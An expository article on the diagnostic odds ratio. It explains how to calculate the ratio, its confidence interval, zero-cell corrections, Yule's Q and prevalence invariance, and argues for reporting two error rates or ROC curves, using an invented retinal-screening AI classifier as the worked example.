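# The Diagnostic Odds Ratio and Its Use in Evaluating Diagnostic AI

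## What the diagnostic odds ratio is and how to calculate it

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) measures how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who do not. It applies to any test with a yes-or-no result, such as a blood test with a cutoff, a radiologist's reading of a scan, or an AI model that classifies photographs as diseased or healthy. A DOR of 1 means the result gives no information about whether a person has the condition. Higher values mean better separation, and there is no upper limit.

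The statistic came to diagnosis from epidemiology, where researchers use odds ratios to express how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003), in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, argued for treating a test result in the same way. Most of the usual measures of test performance come in pairs, and when one test is better on one measure and worse on the other, it is unclear which test is better overall. A single number always gives a ranking, though whether that ranking is useful is disputed.

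### The four counts and the usual measures

Suppose an AI model reads retinal photographs of 1,000 people and labels each person positive or negative for an eye disease. (The example is invented, and the numbers are round on purpose.) A specialist also examines all 1,000, and her diagnosis serves as the reference standard, the method that decides who really has the condition. She finds the disease in 100 people. The model flags 90 of those and misses 10. Among the 900 healthy people it wrongly flags 90 and correctly clears 810. These four counts form the confusion matrix:

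| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 90 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 180 |
| AI negative | 10 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, TP/(TP + FN), and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, TN/(TN + FP). Both are 90% in this example. The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, or 10%.

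Those measures are calculated down the columns of the table, while the predictive values are calculated across the rows. Predictive values matter more to someone who has received a test result. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative results that are correct, here 810 of 820, or 98.8%.

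Likelihood ratios use odds to connect the columns to the rows. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The positive likelihood ratio (LR+) is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that factor. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, which is the same 50% predictive value as before. The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a negative result multiplies the original odds by that factor, giving 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. A useful test has an LR+ above 1 and an LR− below 1. Either condition implies the other, as *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) notes in applying these diagnostic measures to the planning of animal experiments.

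Few tests produce only a yes or no. A model of this kind typically computes a score for each photograph, and someone chooses a threshold above which the model calls a case positive. Whiting, Sterne and colleagues (2008), in *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, reviewed studies of diagnostic tests from 2004 and found no test that truly had only two possible results. In their worked example, CA 19-9, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer, has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 90% at a threshold of 39.3. A lower threshold would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a score that separates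 the two groups perfectly.

A DOR, like the confusion matrix it is calculated from, describes a test at only one threshold. The distributions of scores in people with and without the condition determine how much the DOR changes when the threshold moves.

### Four routes to the same number

By definition, the DOR is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. In the retinal example, diseased people test positive at odds of 90 to 10, which is 9. Healthy people test positive at odds of 90 to 810, which is 1/9. Dividing 9 by 1/9 gives 81. In terms of the counts, the division simplifies to a cross-product, the two correct cells multiplied together over the two wrong ones:

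DOR = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN) = (90 × 810) / (90 × 10) = 72,900 / 900 = 81

A reader who has only sensitivity and specificity can multiply the odds of being right in each group:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)] = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 81

The likelihood ratios lead to the same place. A positive result multiplies the starting odds of disease by LR+ and a negative result multiplies them by LR−, so dividing one factor by the other compares the odds after a positive result with the odds after a negative one:

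DOR = LR+ / LR− = 9 / (1/9) = 81

And so do the predictive values:

DOR = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [NPV / (1 − NPV)] = (90 / 90) × (810 / 10) = 1 × 81 = 81

The calculations agree because the totals cancel, which would happen with any numbers, not just round ones. Sensitivity is TP/100 and its complement is FN/100, so dividing one by the other leaves TP/FN. The 900 cancels in the same way for specificity, as do the row totals, 180 and 820, for the predictive values. Each calculation therefore reduces to the same cross-product, and prevalence drops out for the same reason. The DOR can be read in two equally valid ways: the odds of testing positive are 81 times as high in people with the disease as in those without it, and the odds of disease are 81 times as high in people who test positive as in those who test negative.

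The figure of 81 is a ratio of odds, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. The ratios of probabilities in the example are smaller. A diseased person is 9 times as likely to test positive as a healthy one (90% against 10%), and a person with a positive result is 41 times as likely to be diseased as a person with a negative one (50% against 1.2%).

Rounding can change the DOR more than one might expect. Using an NPV of 98.8% instead of 810/820 raises the DOR from 81 to 82, and using 99% raises it to 99. Glas and colleagues report a sensitivity of 69%, a specificity of 93% and a DOR of 31 for ultrasound used to detect the spread of ovarian cancer to the lining of the abdomen, but the two rounded percentages give a DOR of 29.6. Rounding alone causes this error, which grows as either percentage gets close to 100, so anyone recomputing a DOR from a publication should look for the counts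 first.

Statistical software often reports the DOR under another name in the output of a logistic regression. This is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it fits a coefficient to each predictor. When disease is the outcome and the test result (1 or 0) is the only predictor, the DOR is *e* raised to the power of the test result's coefficient. For the retinal model the coefficient is 4.39, and e^4.39 is 81.

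### The range, the null value and the log scale

The DOR ranges from 0 to infinity. It equals 1 when diseased and healthy people have the same odds of a positive result, as when a model flags a random 30% of each group.

An odds ratio that is considered large for a risk factor is poor for a diagnostic test. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a risk factor that raises the probability of depression from 30% to 60%, which is an odds ratio of 3.5. That is a substantial effect for a risk factor, but a test with the same ratio could have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, so it would miss four in ten patients and raise a false alarm in three in ten healthy people. Whiting and colleagues suggest that a test needs a ratio on the order of 100 to classify people effectively. By that standard, the retinal model's ratio of 81 is decent.

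When sensitivity or specificity is already high, small changes in error rates also produce very large changes in the DOR. If the retinal model's sensitivity rose from 90% to 99% and its specificity stayed the same, the DOR would rise from 81 to 891.

A DOR below 1 means that the odds of a positive result are higher among the healthy than among the diseased. A classifier with such a value has usually learned a real pattern but reports it in reverse. *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models* (Foulle, 2025) attributes most such cases to an accidental swap of the class labels, which can be fixed by swapping them back. If the retinal model's output had been coded the wrong way round, the table would hold 10 true positives, 90 false negatives, 810 false positives and 90 true negatives, for a DOR of 1/81, or 0.012. In a small study, a useless test can also produce a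 value slightly below 1 by chance, so it is worth checking the confidence interval before reversing the labels.

DORs of 81 and 1/81 (about 0.012) describe equally strong associations in opposite directions, but this is hard to see because all values worse than chance lie between 0 and 1, while values better than chance can be any number above 1. Taking the natural logarithm makes the scale symmetric around the null value, so that 1 becomes 0, 81 becomes 4.39 and 1/81 becomes −4.39. It also turns products into sums. The log DOR is the log odds of a correct result in people with the disease plus the log odds of a correct result in people without it, which is 2.197 + 2.197 in the example.

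Statisticians also prefer logs because estimates of the log odds ratio follow a normal distribution more closely than estimates of the ratio itself, as *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes* explains. Raw ratios have a long right tail, so a few very large values can distort their average. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that turn microscope images of cells into numerical descriptions, computes an odds ratio for each query. In one task, 83% of those ratios were exactly zero, yet their arithmetic mean was 32.1. The benchmark therefore uses the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logs and converting back.

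### The confidence interval

A DOR from a sample is an estimate, and usually a loose one. The standard error of the log DOR has a simple formula:

SE(log DOR) = √(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN)

For the retinal model, the sum under the root is 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10 + 1/810 = 0.1235, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.351. The 95% interval for the log DOR is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.394 ± 0.689, or 3.706 to 5.083. Exponentiating both ends gives an interval for the DOR of about 41 to 161. Because the interval is symmetric on the log scale, each end differs from 81 by a factor of about two, which puts the upper end farther from 81 than the lower end.

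The interval is wide for a study of 1,000 people, mainly because the smallest cell has only ten people in it. Those ten missed patients contribute 0.1 of the 0.1235, or about 81% of the variance. If the researchers had photographed another 8,100 healthy people and found the same false positive rate, the interval would have narrowed only to about 42 to 156. Ten times as many people in both groups would have narrowed it to about 65 to 101. If the model had caught one more of the 100 patients, the DOR would have been 91 instead of 81.

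Published intervals are often wider than this. In the ovarian cancer data that Glas and colleagues reanalyzed, magnetic resonance imaging had the highest DOR for detecting spread to the abdominal lining, 77, with an interval from 18 to 340. Of the 175 patients scanned, 41 had such spread. A sensitivity of 95% means that the scan missed two of them, and this small count accounts for most of the uncertainty in the DOR.

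### When a cell is zero

The formulas fail when a cell in the table is zero, which happens with both good tests and small studies. If there are no false negatives or no false positives, the denominator of the cross-product is zero and the DOR is infinite or undefined. If there are no true positives or no true negatives, the DOR is normally 0, which has no logarithm. The standard error is undefined in all these cases because it contains 1/0.

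The usual remedy for a zero cell is to add 0.5 to all four cells, which is called a continuity correction or the Haldane–Anscombe correction. For example, *The diagnostic accuracy of isothermal nucleic acid point-of-care tests for human coronaviruses*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies), added 0.5 to the counts when calculating DORs. The value 0.5 is a convention, and some researchers choose differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of fetal cardiac magnetic resonance imaging*, another meta-analysis, added 1 to every cell of studies that had no false positives, but left studies with no true negatives unchanged to avoid distorting specificity.

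The choice of constant can greatly affect the DOR. Suppose the retinal model had caught all 100 patients, with the same 90 false alarms. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives a DOR of (100.5 × 810.5)/(90.5 × 0.5), or about 1,800. Adding 1 instead halves it to about 900, because the false-negative cell contains only the added constant. With the 0.5 correction, the interval runs from about 111 to 29,000. Its lower end still gives a rough idea of how bad the model could be, but the estimate of 1,800 is mostly a product of the correction.

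Researchers disagree about how much bias adding 0.5 introduces, and in which direction. *Small Study Effects in Diagnostic Imaging Accuracy*, a review of whether smaller imaging studies report inflated accuracy, added 0.5 to all its values and called the method approximately unbiased, but acknowledged that it might have skewed the DORs enough to hide part of the effect under study. *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews* (Ades, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) states that the correction biases estimates towards the null, while *MorphoHELM* warns of an error away from the null.

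These statements are compatible because they concern different situations. Uncorrected odds ratios are too high on average in small samples. Liu drew 50,000 samples of 100 people from a simulated population with a true odds ratio of 9.33, and the estimates from Fisher's exact test (a standard procedure for small tables) averaged 11.15. Adding 0.5 lowers a high ratio, so in moderately filled tables the two errors partly cancel. On the log scale, they cancel well enough to make the correction approximately unbiased.

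Adding 0.5 to every cell moves the DOR too far toward 1 when the table is sparse. The full retinal table has no zeros, and applying the correction anyway lowers its DOR only from 81 to 77. In a study of 100 people with the same proportions (9, 1, 9 and 81), the correction lowers the DOR from 81 to 54.

*MorphoHELM* adds 0.5 to every cell only when a table contains a zero, because the correction can make a useless test appear to have some skill when the groups differ in size. For example, if a model flags 1 of 10 diseased people and 10 of 100 healthy ones, its DOR is exactly 1, but adding 0.5 to every cell raises it to 1.36.

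The largest body of evidence on the harm from adding 0.5 comes from pooled treatment trials, where the odds ratio compares patients on a drug with patients off it. Ades and colleagues cite a survey of 885 meta-analyses that included studies with zero cells. Of these, 64% used the Mantel–Haenszel method with software that added 0.5 by default, and in about 30% of cases the resulting odds ratio was off by 25% or more. The correction was unnecessary, because Mantel–Haenszel sums the cross-products over all the trials before dividing, so one empty cell does no harm. *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (2026) also advises against 0.5 corrections and develops a pooling method that adds nothing to the data. The survey's percentages may not carry over to diagnostic tests, but the distortion could be larger there, because good tests have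 odds ratios much further from 1 than most treatments do, which leaves more room for a pull towards 1.

### Bounded versions and Yule's Q

The DOR has no upper limit, so it is awkward to chart or to compare with measures that have a maximum of 1. Two simple formulas convert it to a fixed range without changing how it ranks tests.

The first is DOR/(DOR + 1), which runs from 0 to 1 with chance at 0.5. It treats the DOR as odds and converts them to a probability, 81/82 = 0.988 for the retinal model. The probability has a concrete meaning. Pick one diseased and one healthy person at random, and suppose the model gives them different results. The chance that the positive one is the diseased one is 0.988. (The figure coincides with the model's NPV only because the PPV in this example happens to be 50%.)

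The second is (DOR − 1)/(DOR + 1), which runs from −1 to 1 with chance at 0. For the retinal model it is 80/82 = 0.976. In terms of the counts it is (TP × TN − FP × FN)/(TP × TN + FP × FN). This measure is much older than the DOR. The British statistician George Udny Yule published it in 1900 as a general measure of association between two yes-or-no attributes and named it Q, after the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, Yule (1912) wrote that he had "simply written down" a formula that was 0 for independent attributes and ±1 at the extremes. One of his examples was a smallpox epidemic in Sheffield, where 3,951 of 4,151 vaccinated patients and 278 of 552 unvaccinated patients recovered. The odds ratio there is 19.5 and Q is 0.90. Yule admired the formula's simplicity but regretted that he could find no easily understood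 meaning for its denominator. In terms of the random pair, the denominator counts the pairs with different results, and Q is the share of those pairs that the test orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly.

Foulle proposed the same expression in 2025, under the name "centered odds", as a normalized DOR for machine learning. It is appealing partly because it is defined for some tables where the DOR is undefined, including those with no false negatives. It is undefined only when the classifier gives everyone the same answer.

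Yule had already recognized a drawback of Q, which is that it reaches 1 whenever one kind of error is absent, however common the other kind is. The retinal model that detected all 100 patients and wrongly flagged 90 healthy people would score 1, and it would still score 1 if it wrongly flagged 800. Both bounded versions also compress the differences between good tests. The DOR interval from 41 to 161 becomes 0.952 to 0.988 on the Q scale, so a reader could easily mistake a fourfold range for a precise estimate.

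## The case for a single number that ignores prevalence

Glas and colleagues make their case for the DOR with data from 280 women with suspected ovarian cancer. Radiologists used ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for spread to the lining of the abdomen, though not every woman had all three scans. Surgery and tissue analysis served as the reference standard.

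| Scan | Women scanned | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 262 | 69% | 93% | 10 | 0.33 | 31 (15–67) |
| CT | 212 | 92% | 81% | 5.1 | 0.10 | 51 (17–151) |
| MRI | 175 | 95% | 80% | 4.8 | 0.06 | 77 (18–340) |

Ultrasound produces the fewest false alarms and MRI misses the fewest cases, so the paired measures don't show which test is best overall. The likelihood ratios have the same problem, because a positive ultrasound is the strongest evidence of spread and a negative MRI is the strongest evidence against it. Glas and colleagues therefore consider three single-number measures.

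One such number is accuracy, the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly. Its weakness is that it depends on prevalence whenever sensitivity and specificity differ. If 25% of patients have spread, ultrasound classifies 87% of patients correctly and MRI 84%. If 60% have it, ultrasound classifies 79% correctly and MRI 89%. Ultrasound is more accurate when prevalence is below one third and MRI when it is above, even though each scan's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

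Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, avoids that problem. Glas and colleagues object only that its values are hard to interpret, and they prefer the DOR because epidemiologists already know odds ratios. This is a weak reason, because Youden's index is just the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In this example it also puts the scans in the same order as the DOR (0.62, 0.73 and 0.75). The better reasons for choosing the DOR, covered below, are mathematical.

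The ranking is also less certain than the three DORs suggest. MRI's DOR is 2.5 times that of ultrasound, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 13, so the data are compatible with MRI being far better or with ultrasound having about twice MRI's DOR. The interval is only a rough check because it treats the two groups of women as independent, and they overlapped.

For spread to the liver the order reverses, with DORs of 54 for ultrasound, 17 for CT and 15 for MRI. However, only five women in each of the CT and MRI groups had liver metastases, and each scan found two of the five. One more detection would have more than doubled either DOR. Glas and colleagues conclude that ultrasound also does better for lymph nodes, but the DORs they report are practically equal, at 6.0 for ultrasound and 6.1 for CT.

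### Why prevalence cancels

Suppose a second group of people differs from the first only in its share of diseased people. The test behaves as before within each group, so every diseased count is multiplied by some number v and every healthy count by some number u. The DOR of the new table is

(v × TP × u × TN) / (u × FP × v × FN) = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

Both multipliers appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel.

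In the retinal example, 100 of 1,000 people had the disease. Multiplying the healthy counts by 11 while keeping those 100 patients gives a table of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%: 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 990 false positives and 8,910 true negatives. The DOR is (90 × 8,910)/(990 × 10), which is still 81. The PPV falls from 50% to 8.3% because false positives rise from 90 to 990 while true positives stay at 90. The odds that a positive result is correct therefore fall by a factor of 11, and the odds that a negative result is correct rise by the same factor, from 81 to 891. The DOR is the product of these two odds, so it does not change.

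The DOR shares this property with many other measures. Sensitivity becomes (v × TP)/(v × TP + v × FN), where v cancels, and u cancels from specificity in the same way. Measures calculated only from sensitivity and specificity, including both likelihood ratios and Youden's index, therefore stay the same. The AUROC also stays the same, because multiplying the diseased group by v and the healthy group by u multiplies both the number of correctly ordered diseased–healthy pairs and the total number of pairs by uv.

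Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sorted 22 measures by this criterion and checked them on two tables with the same sensitivity and specificity, one at 10% prevalence and one at 1%. Eleven measures, including the DOR, stayed the same. The other eleven changed, including accuracy, both predictive values and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and true labels). Baygin and colleagues caution that the sorting covers only changes in the mix of diseased and healthy people. Real populations usually differ in other ways too.

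Foulle builds on the proof by defining a measure as prevalence-invariant if its value is the same for every positive u and v. It follows that any such measure is a function of sensitivity and specificity. Foulle argues for using one with an extreme example. A model classifies 999 of 1,000 positive cases and 999 of 1,000 negative cases correctly, so its precision (the machine-learning name for PPV) is 0.999. Copying the negative cases a million times lowers precision to 0.000998, although the same model classifies every case as it did before. Foulle argues that a model cannot be both good and bad, so a measure of the model's own quality should not change when the negative cases are copied. The DOR is 998,001 in both data sets.

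That reasoning is sound if the question is how well the model separates two groups. But the drop in precision matters to a person who tests positive in the second data set, because about 999 in 1,000 positive results there are wrong.

Foulle also proves that the relative risk approaches the DOR as prevalence approaches zero, which makes the DOR easier to interpret when a disease is rare. The relative risk is the probability of disease after a positive result divided by the probability after a negative one. In the retinal example, it rises from 41 at 10% prevalence to 74 at 1%, and approaches the DOR of 81 as prevalence falls further.

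### Samples with a fixed number of patients

Prevalence invariance matters in practice because researchers often choose the prevalence in their studies. At 1% prevalence, they would have to photograph about 10,000 people to find 100 with the disease. A case-control study is much cheaper because they can run the model on photographs of 100 people already known to have the disease and 100 known to be free of it.

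With the retinal model's error rates, the researchers would count 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 10 false positives and 90 true negatives. The PPV in this sample is 90%, but that figure depends on their decision to recruit equal groups and would badly mislead a clinic where 1% of people are ill. The DOR is (90 × 90)/(10 × 10) = 81, as in the full population. Its 95% interval is 32 to 204, compared with 42 to 156 in the study of 10,000 people. The smaller sample loses surprisingly little precision because both studies have only ten false negatives.

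Epidemiologists have relied on the same fact since the 1950s. A case-control study of smoking and lung cancer can show how much more common smoking is among patients than among controls, but researchers want to know how much more common cancer is among smokers. The odds ratio is the same in both directions, so the first comparison supplies the second. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* traces this idea to Jerome Cornfield's work of 1951 and applies it to diagnostic tests. The odds of disease after a positive result and after a negative one each depend on prevalence, but the DOR compares them without requiring the prevalence to be known.

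This assumes that the cases and controls resemble the diseased and healthy people in the population. Recruiting only advanced cases and perfectly healthy volunteers changes the test's error rates, and the algebra does not correct for that.

### Rescaling the test results as well

Multiplying the diseased and healthy counts by different numbers leaves the DOR, Youden's index and the likelihood ratios unchanged. If the positive and negative counts are also multiplied by different numbers, the DOR still stays the same, but the other measures generally change.

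This can happen in a real study. Specialist examinations are expensive, so researchers may examine everyone the retinal model flags but only a random tenth of the people it clears. They would then expect 90 true positives, 90 false positives, 1 false negative and 81 true negatives. The table compares that sample with the original one and with the population at 1% prevalence.

| Measure | Original sample, 10% prevalence | Healthy counts × 11, 1% prevalence | One in ten negatives examined |
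|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 47.4% |
| LR+ | 9 | 9 | 1.9 |
| LR− | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Youden's index | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| PPV | 50% | 8.3% | 50% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| DOR | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Only the DOR is the same in all three columns. Researchers who know they examined one negative in ten can correct the other measures by multiplying the negative counts by ten. The DOR needs no correction, even if nobody recorded the fraction. But it becomes very imprecise, with an interval of about 11 to 595, because it now depends on a single missed patient.

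Yule considered this property "most important" in a measure of association, and his data on three groups of smallpox patients show why. The recovery rate was higher among vaccinated patients than unvaccinated ones by 0.448 in Sheffield, 0.358 in two London hospitals and 0.110 in Leicester, which puts Leicester far behind. Leicester moves up to second if one instead takes the vaccinated share of patients who recovered and subtracts the vaccinated share of those who died. This gives 0.512 for Sheffield, 0.491 for Leicester and 0.466 for London. Leicester's epidemic was mild, so 88% of unvaccinated patients recovered and the first difference could not have exceeded 0.12 however well the vaccine worked. Each group's odds ratio is the same in both comparisons, at about 19.5 for Sheffield, 13.5 for Leicester and 9.2 for London.

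Yule also imagined a hospital that tries a new remedy, first on a few patients and eventually on nearly all, while the death rates with and without the remedy stay constant. The ordinary correlation between treatment and recovery would still rise and then fall as the share of treated patients grew, and he thought any sensible person would find that puzzling.

A. W. F. Edwards showed in *The Measure of Association in a 2 × 2 Table* (1963) that any measure unaffected by both kinds of rescaling must be a function of the odds ratio. *Size Invariant Measures of Association* (Negri and Sprumont, 2014) recounts this result and also credits Leo Goodman with it in 1965. The retinal table shows why it holds. Dividing the positive results, 90 and 90, by 90 and the negative results, 10 and 810, by 10 turns the four cells into 1, 1, 1 and 81. A measure unaffected by such rescaling must give this table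 the same value as the original, so its value can depend only on the 81, which is the DOR. Any other table reduces in the same way, though it may also need one division of the healthy counts. The log DOR and Yule's Q have the property because they are the DOR on another scale.

How much this matters depends on whether it is reasonable to ignore both kinds of rescaling, and Negri and Sprumont doubt that it usually is. A hospital can decide how many patients to treat, but it cannot decide to multiply the number who die, so they find it more compelling to require invariance on one side only, at least where one attribute causes the other. This is usually the case in diagnosis, since the disease affects the test result. Unless a study samples people by their test results, a measure that ignores prevalence may be enough, and Youden's index also ignores prevalence.

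*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) raises a more basic objection. The odds ratio measures how strongly two events depend on each other, taking the frequency of each as given. But a classifier's positive results are meant to coincide with the disease, and an evaluation should also judge how often it gives a positive result. This explains why, when one kind of error is absent, the other has no effect on the DOR or on Q, a drawback Yule recognized in Q.

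Edwards's result also does not prove that the DOR stays the same when the threshold moves. It applies when all positive results are multiplied by one number and all negative results by another. Lowering a threshold instead turns some negative results into positive ones, and the fraction that changes differs between diseased and healthy people.

### Logistic regression and conditional DORs

Glas and colleagues see a further advantage in the DOR's connection to logistic regression. With one yes-or-no test, the model is

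log odds of disease = α + βx

where x is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. The log odds are α after a negative result and α + β after a positive one, so β is the log DOR and exp(β) is the DOR.

Prevalence affects only α. In the retinal example, when prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, α falls from −4.39 to −6.79 while β stays at 4.39. A regression fitted to case-control data therefore estimates β correctly but α incorrectly, so its predicted probabilities are wrong until someone adjusts α to the true prevalence.

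The regression can also include several predictors at once. The exponential of each yes-or-no predictor's coefficient is then a conditional DOR, which describes what that predictor contributes when the others are held fixed. Glas and colleagues take an example from a study of heart rhythm disorders in general practice:

log odds of arrhythmia = −4.40 + 0.051 × age + 0.47 × male + 1.11 × palpitations + 0.78 × breathlessness + 0.45 × heart medication

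The conditional DOR for palpitations is exp(1.11), or 3.0. For breathlessness it is 2.2, and for heart medication 1.6. Take a 40-year-old woman with none of the other signs. Palpitations raise her probability of arrhythmia from about 9% to 22%. For a 60-year-old man they raise it from about 30% to 56%. The probabilities rise by different amounts, but in both cases the odds triple. (The coefficient for age works differently: exp(0.051) is 1.05, the factor by which the odds grow with each year.)

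A conditional DOR depends on which other predictors are in the model. If the doctors added an electrocardiogram to the equation, the value for palpitations would probably change, and they would have to refit the model to find out. This dependence helps show whether a new test adds anything to the other predictors. If the retinal model mostly detected signs of age, for example, it could have a high DOR on its own but a conditional DOR close to 1 once the regression included age.

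### More than two classes

Many classifiers choose among several diagnoses, and Foulle extends the DOR to them by defining one for each pair of classes. For classes A and B, it is the number of A cases labelled A times the number of B cases labelled B, divided by the number of A cases labelled B times the number of B cases labelled A. With more than two classes, this no longer gives a single number, since three classes have three DORs and ten have 45.

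High values also guarantee less than they do with two classes. One of Foulle's examples has five cases in each of three classes:

| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The DOR for A and B is (2 × 2)/(1 × 3), or 1.33, and the other two are infinite because each has a zero in the denominator. All three are above 1, yet the model gives the label A to three of the five B cases and only two of the five A cases, so the label A is better evidence for B than for A. Foulle counts a model as better than random only if each label is at least as common in its own class as in every other class, and strictly more common in at least one of these comparisons. Such a model always has pairwise DORs of at least 1, but the model in this table fails the condition even though its pairwise DORs are all above 1.

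A common shortcut is to test one class against all the rest, which produces an ordinary two-by-two table, but the resulting DOR can change with the prevalence of the other classes. In the example, the DOR for A against the rest is (2 × 7)/(3 × 3), or 1.56. If class B becomes three times as common and the model's behaviour stays the same, this DOR falls to (2 × 11)/(9 × 3), or 0.81, which is worse than chance. The DOR for A and B alone is still 1.33. The proof of prevalence independence assumes that every count in the "healthy" group grows by the same factor, but "the rest" combines B and C, and only B grew.

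Negri and Sprumont show that any measure of a larger table that is unaffected by both kinds of rescaling depends only on the odds ratios of the two-by-two tables within it. A three-by-three table has four independent odds ratios, so even Foulle's three pairwise DORs omit some of the information.

### Two kinds of error in one number

Glas and colleagues concede that the DOR cannot weigh missed cases and false alarms separately. They recommend it for comparing tests when the balance between the two errors "is not of immediate importance". The formula fixes that balance regardless of how harmful each error is. If the odds of a correct result double among diseased people and halve among healthy people, the DOR stays the same.

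In the ovarian cancer study, the harm from each kind of error could easily determine which test is preferable. Among 100 women with spread to the abdominal lining and 100 without, ultrasound would miss 31 and wrongly flag 7, while MRI would miss 5 and wrongly flag 20. MRI has the higher DOR, but a surgeon who mainly wants to avoid operating because of a false alarm could reasonably prefer ultrasound. To choose, she would need both error rates and the prevalence among her own patients.

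## The case for reporting two error rates or a whole ROC curve

The retinal model from the earlier examples has a DOR of 81 because its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Other models could reach the same figure in very different ways. A strict model that rarely flags anyone might find 50% of patients and clear 98.8% of healthy people. A lenient one might find 99% of patients and clear only 45% of healthy people. With 100 patients and 900 healthy people, the results would be:

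| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients missed | False alarms | LR+ | LR− | Youden's index | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | 90% | 90% | 10 | 90 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 81 |
| Strict | 50% | 98.8% | 50 | 11 | 41 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 81 |
| Lenient | 99% | 45% | 1 | 495 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 81 |

The strict model misses half the people with the condition, and the lenient one would lead to more than half of healthy people being referred to a specialist unnecessarily. The chance that a positive result is correct ranges from 17% to 82%. Someone who knew only the DORs could not tell which model to use for screening and which before a risky operation.

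### Curves of equal DOR

The sensitivity and false positive rate (FPR) of a yes-or-no test place it at a single point on the ROC graph. Fixing the DOR at some value D and solving for sensitivity gives all the points that share that DOR:

sensitivity = (D × FPR) / (1 + (D − 1) × FPR)

For a DOR of 81 and an FPR of 10%, the sensitivity is 8.1/9, or 90%. The full curve starts in the bottom left corner, where a test flags nobody, and ends in the top right corner, where it flags everybody. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, drew such curves for ten measures of accuracy and showed that those for the log odds ratio are hyperbolas. A DOR of 1 gives the straight diagonal of a useless test, and higher values bend the curve towards the top left corner. Each curve is symmetric, so swapping a test's sensitivity and specificity leaves its DOR unchanged.

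However high the DOR, a curve of constant DOR still reaches the lower-left and upper-right corners of the ROC plot. A test that misses 99% of patients with the disease and wrongly flags one healthy person in 8,000 also has a DOR of about 81.

The slope of the curve shows how the DOR trades one kind of error against the other. At the retinal model's point the slope is 1, so if the FPR rises by one percentage point, sensitivity must also rise by about one point to keep the DOR at 81. For the strict model, a rise of 0.1 points in the FPR requires about 2 more points of sensitivity. For the lenient model, a rise of one point in the FPR requires only 0.04 more points. These exchange rates are arbitrary, and so is the one-for-one rate that Youden's index always uses.

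The psychiatric statistician Helena Kraemer had raised this problem for measures of risk factors in general. Kraemer (1999) argued that every such measure has a built-in trade-off between false positives and false negatives, often without the user's knowledge, and that users should choose a measure whose trade-off fits their decision. Kraemer (2004), in *Reconsidering the odds ratio as a measure of 2×2 association*, used ROC methods to examine why odds ratios often give puzzling or misleading results. She concluded that the odds ratio is one of many possible measures and does not deserve to be the "gold standard". She recommended weighted kappa for comparing a yes-or-no test with a yes-or-no criterion.

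Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the user decides how much each kind of error counts. If only missed cases count, it equals sensitivity minus the share of people flagged, all divided by the share not flagged. The retinal model flags 18% of people, so it scores (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.88, while the strict model scores 0.47 and the lenient one 0.98. If only false alarms count, the retinal model scores 0.44, the strict one 0.80 and the lenient one 0.07. With equal weights, the retinal and strict models tie at 0.59, and the lenient model scores 0.14. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, which the user has to choose openly. The drawback is that kappa, unlike the DOR, changes with prevalence.

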